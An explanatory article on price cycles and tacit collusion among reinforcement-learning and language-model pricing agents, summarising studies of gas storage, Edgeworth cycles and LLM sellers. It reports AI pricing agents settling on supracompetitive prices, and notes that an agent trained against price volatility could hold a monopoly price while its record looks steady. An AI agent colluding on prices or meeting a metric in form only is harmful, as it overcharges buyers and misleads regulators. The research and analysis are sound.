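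The cars in both versions also respond gradually, because their charging cost includes a small term proportional to the square of the power. Without this term, charging would cost the same in any hour when prices are equal, as in the battery example. With it, a price that is 0.02 lower in one period than in another makes each car draw 1 kilowatt more in the cheaper period, unless it reaches a limit. If all 336 cars are connected, that adds up to 336 kilowatts, more than half of the original peak. A price change that is small relative to the allowed range of 0.001 to 1 can therefore move a large load, which is why the team kept the steps very small.

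Shrinking steps make convergence easier to prove, but they leave the tariff less able to adapt if drivers change their habits. The team suggests restarting the sequence of steps from time to time, from the latest prices. Each restart brings back larger steps, so the operator has to check that they are still small enough for the number of cars responding to the tariff at that time.

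## What happens when agents set prices in a market?

Gas demand peaks in winter, so storage operators buy gas in summer and sell it when it is scarce. In *Natural-gas storage modelling by deep reinforcement learning*, Balaconi, Glielmo and Taboga (2025) trained agents to do this in a simulation of the Italian gas market. They modelled the operator as the only seller with the power to set prices.

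### A penalty for changing the price

Each month for 30 simulated years, the agent sets a price between 0.01 and 100. Producers and customers respond slowly, and the storage covers any gap between supply and demand. The reward is the month's profit minus penalties, including at least 1,000 whenever the storage runs out or overflows. The penalty for changing the price is 20 times the squared change in its logarithm:

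| Price change in one month | Change in log price | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10% rise | 0.095 | 0.18 |
| 50% rise | 0.405 | 3.29 |
| 50% fall | −0.693 | 9.61 |
| From 0.01 to 100 | 9.21 | 1,697 |

A full store costs 0.015 a month to maintain, so the penalty for a 10% rise equals the cost of keeping it full for a year. The penalty for a 50% rise exceeds the cost of filling an empty store at a price of 1. Because the penalty depends on the square of the change, spreading the 50% rise evenly over four months reduces the total penalty from 3.29 to 0.82.

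After 4,000 training steps, the best agent's price swung widely with the seasons, and the operator lost money. After 1.5 million steps, the swings were much smaller and the operator made a profit. Volatility fell steadily during training, while profit rose unevenly and sometimes dropped as prices became steadier. Because the final policy did better on both counts, these results do not show how much the penalty reduces profit. Measuring that would require comparing agents trained with different penalty weights.

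The standard deviation of the simulated price's monthly log changes was 27%, compared with 17% in European gas futures from 2010 to 2024 and 25% from 2020 to 2024. This similarity is weak evidence that the simulator is realistic, because Balaconi and colleagues chose the reward weights partly to make the simulated price as volatile as the real one. The match in seasonal pattern is better evidence, because they did not choose the weights to produce it.

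Past volatility may not be the right target either. A higher penalty weight would protect customers from sudden changes but also discourage the operator from raising the price quickly in a shortage. Somebody has to decide how much profit and flexibility to give up for steadier prices. The penalty also ignores the price level, so a constant price of 2 is penalized no more than a constant price of 1.

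### How undercutting produces a cycle

With several sellers, prices can swing even if costs and demand never change. Suppose two sellers sell the same product, which costs them nothing to supply, and ten buyers each buy one unit per turn from the cheaper seller. The sellers take turns choosing a whole-number price from 1 to 10.

1. Both start at 10, share the buyers and earn 50 each.
2. One cuts its price to 9, wins all ten buyers and earns 90.
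3. The other now sells nothing, so it cuts its price to 8 and earns 80. The undercutting continues until one of them charges 1.
4. The other could match that price and earn 5 a turn. If it returns to 10 instead, it earns nothing for two turns, but its rival moves up to 9, and it can then charge 8 and earn 80.

This is an Edgeworth cycle. Each seller wants the other to raise its price first, because the seller that raises first earns nothing while the rival in step 4 earns 10 and then 90. Holt and colleagues explain that this is why price rises come at random times in the standard model, which Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole published in 1988. If one seller always raised its price immediately, the other would always wait.

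In Francis Edgeworth's original example, sellers had limited capacity, so a seller could charge more once its rival had sold out. *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports more volatile pricing among learning agents in such a market.

Cycles also occur between automated sellers in real markets. Holt and colleagues say they have become common in online retail, citing a 2021 study by Leon Musolff of the repricing programs that many Amazon sellers use. Fixed rules can even make prices rise without limit. If one seller always charges 1% less than its rival's last price and the rival always charges 20% more than the first seller's, each round multiplies both prices by about 1.19, so they rise more than tenfold in 14 rounds.

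### How two learning agents produce the same pattern

Q-learning agents can undercut each other without planning to. Xu and Zhao (2026), in *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*, studied agents that do not observe past prices. Each agent usually charges the price with the highest estimated long-run profit and occasionally tries one at random. It then updates the estimate for that price only, moving it towards

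profit + δ × (highest current estimate)

where δ, the discount factor, is the weight on future profit.

Suppose both agents charge 8 and one happens to try 7. The agent charging 7 wins all the buyers, its estimate for 7 rises, and it keeps charging 7. The other agent sells nothing at 8, so its estimate for 8 falls until another price looks better. It may try several prices before it finds one below 7. The first agent then sells nothing, and its estimate for 7 starts to fall. Each price change alters the other agent's profit and therefore its estimates.

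Prices rise again because the agents overestimate the value of low prices. Suppose δ is 0.9 and an agent earns 5 a round at its usual price, which gives an estimate of 5/(1 − 0.9) = 50. If it tries a low price and earns only 1, the formula moves that price's estimate towards 1 + 0.9 × 50 = 46, although charging that price forever would be worth only 10. When undercutting later brings the agents down to such a price, even the agent with the lower price earns too little to keep its estimate that high. The estimate falls, both agents switch to higher prices, and the undercutting starts again.

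### Do the cycles last?

Xu and Zhao prove that if the agents stop trying random prices, they eventually settle on the same price, which can be any price on the list. If they keep trying random prices, but very rarely, in the long run they charge the competitive price almost all the time. The competitive price is the lowest on the list, and neither seller gains by changing its price alone when both charge it.

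The cycles end because each one reduces the agents' overestimates. While an agent keeps charging one price, only that price's estimate changes. The agent abandons the price when this estimate falls below the unchanged estimate for another price, so the abandoned price has a lower estimate than when the agent adopted it. The reduction remains even if prices return to their earlier levels.

Random trials can restore the overestimate, which can greatly delay the competitive outcome. Xu and Zhao approximate the process as a random walk towards that outcome. Suppose it is 20 steps away. If each trial moves the agents one step closer with probability 60% and one step back with probability 40%, they need 90 trials on average, according to the formula. If the probabilities are reversed, they need about 50,000. A high discount factor pushes the agents towards the slow case. In simulations, the agents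 reached the competitive price much sooner when at least one of them never tried unprofitable prices.

Other learning algorithms can also be slow. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) simulated pairs of standard algorithms in a market where the cheaper seller wins every buyer. Most pairs ended near the competitive price. However, when neither algorithm learned from its rival's prices, the median time to reach that price was 600,000 rounds, or 68 years for sellers that change prices every hour. Two agents using an algorithm called UCB were still charging close to the maximum price after 10 million rounds.

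Agents that observe past prices can keep cycling through prices even after learning has stopped. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learning agents that based each price on both agents' previous prices. Each agent had 15 prices to choose from, so there were 225 possible combinations of previous prices. Once learning stops, the same combination always leads to the same next prices, so the sequence must repeat within 225 rounds. About 60% of the pairs settled on fixed prices and the rest on a repeating cycle. The paper does not report how much prices varied within the cycles or whether they resembled Edgeworth cycles.

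### Cycles that help the group

Carissimo, Nagler and Nax (2025), in *Cycles and collusion in congestion games under Q-learning*, found similar cycles among 100 agents choosing between three routes. If half take the upper route and half the lower, each trip takes 1.5 units of time. The third route, a shortcut, is never slower for an individual agent, but if everyone takes it, each trip takes 2. As the agents learned, travel times repeatedly dropped towards 1.5 and then slowly rose back towards 2.

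The team traces the cycles to delayed learning. An agent updates its estimate only for the route it took, so its other estimates go out of date. The cycles disappeared when the agents updated all three estimates equally fast. When they updated only the chosen route, fast learning gave short cycles and the lowest average travel times.

These cycles therefore helped the drivers as a group, but an individual driver did better by learning slowly when everyone else learned fast. Designers who each choose the best settings for their own agent would therefore be unlikely to arrive at the settings that help the group most. Among sellers, a similar gain for the group would mean higher profits, probably at the buyers' expense.

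The cycles continued throughout runs of 100,000 rounds. This does not contradict Xu and Zhao's proof, which covers two sellers who extremely rarely choose at random. In these runs, about one of the 100 agents chose at random in each round.

### When steady prices are worse for buyers

A steady monopoly price meets a smoothness target as well as a steady competitive price does. The table compares both with the earlier undercutting example, assuming that a seller raises its price back to 10 as soon as its rival's price reaches 1. The last column applies the gas simulator's penalty to the price buyers pay.

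| Pattern | Average price paid | Average change per turn | Average penalty per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sellers always charge 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Edgeworth cycle | 4.6 | 1.6 | 11.4 |
| Both sellers always charge 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Buyers pay less than half as much in the cycle as they would at the monopoly price. But an agent trained to avoid price changes could learn to keep the price at 10, and its record would show no oscillation.

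Learning agents can reach a high price by chance. *Learning to Charge More* (Chica, Guo and Lerman, 2026; first circulated in 2025) studies Q-learning firms that experiment for a limited time and then always choose the price with the highest estimated value. If all estimates start at zero and every firm happens to charge a high price throughout the experiment, the estimate for that price rises while the estimate for undercutting stays at zero. The firms then never try undercutting, so they never learn that it would be more profitable.

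The paper proves a lower limit on the probability that the high price locks in. With two firms, two prices and two rounds of experiment, each of the four choices is effectively a coin toss, so the probability is at least 1 in 16. With 15 prices, the limit falls to 1 in 50,625. The limit is based on only one way of reaching the high price, so it shows that lock-in is possible but not how common it is. The competitive price can lock in the same way.

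The pairs trained by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso show that high prices can also be stable. On average, their prices were about two thirds of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. The team then forced one agent to undercut the other for one round. The other agent's price fell, but in 98% of pairs both agents returned to their earlier prices or cycle, in about five rounds on average. The pairs that returned to fixed prices were stable by the definition used for machines and power grids.

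Earlier researchers had interpreted the temporary drop as punishment for undercutting, but the agents reacted in much the same way when the team forced one of them to raise its price. An agent could also have increased its long-run profit by an average of 17.5% by responding optimally to its partner's fixed policy. The high prices therefore lasted mainly because the agents had not learned a better response, much as in Chica and colleagues' proof. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched agents from different pairs without further learning, prices fell to only 13% of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level, so the agents' high prices had depended on the particular pair.

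Cycling prices are not reliable evidence of competition either. Holt and colleagues found that fuel stations in two Australian states earned higher margins when their prices cycled, the opposite of their German result. They do not treat cycles as proof of competition or collusion. A regulator therefore needs to compare prices with costs as well as measure how much prices move.

### Sellers run by language models

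A language model can set prices without any training on the market. A prompt describes the business and its recent results, and the model replies with a price. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes an influential early experiment in which GPT-4 agents competed for 300 rounds. The researchers measured prices and profits mainly over the last 50 rounds. A price that alternates between 1.6 and 2.0 has the same average over those rounds as a constant price of 1.8, so the average does not show whether prices oscillated.

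*How Market Volatility Shapes Algorithmic Collusion* (Sravon, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) describes one simulated market in which two sellers set prices using Q-learning, a conventional learning algorithm. Their average price was about halfway from the competitive level to the monopoly level, but their profit was only 4% of the way. The demand formula implies that if both had always charged the average price, their profit would have been about three quarters of the way. Prices must therefore have differed between the sellers, between runs or over time, but the averages do not show which.

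In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) look for evidence of collusion in prices that both converge and stay above the competitive level. Two agents built on the model DeepSeek-R1, both told to value long-term profit, charged 22% more than the competitive price. This markup fell to 10% when one of them was told to value only immediate profit, and to 7% when one had less market data. With five sellers, it was 3%. These results cover price levels and convergence, not the size of any swings.

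*Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026) describes price movements only briefly. Two language-model firms chose how much to produce, and the market price rose gradually before settling within a range above the competitive level.

Bichler and colleagues give the clearest description of swings. Two agents could keep prices high when they saw the full price history and chose a new price every round, but prices moved towards the competitive level when the agents saw summaries of past results and updated their pricing only every 25 rounds.

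Mixing two kinds of agent could cause prices to swing repeatedly. One agent saw its rival's prices and set a high price, while the other could not see them and learned to charge slightly less. The first agent then sometimes cut its price briefly to win buyers before returning to the maximum. This resembles an Edgeworth cycle, but it could keep both sellers' prices above cost. The team's price index measures the average price level, so it does not show how large the swings were.

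Even a completely steady price record does not show how the sellers would react to a disturbance. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, trained a small language model against either a rival that copied the model's last price or one that tried to undercut it. When they then paired each trained model with a copy of itself, both kinds of pair could earn almost the full monopoly profit.

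In a copy of the simulated market, the team forced one seller to cut its price by 10% for one round. Models trained against the copying rival did not respond to the cut. Those trained against the undercutting rival matched the cut in full, which made it unprofitable in four of nine training runs.

Price matching can also turn a brief price change into a lasting oscillation. Suppose two sellers charge 1.81 and each always copies the other's last price. If one charges 1.63 for a single round, the other charges 1.63 in the next round, while the first copies the old price of 1.81. They then swap prices every round indefinitely.
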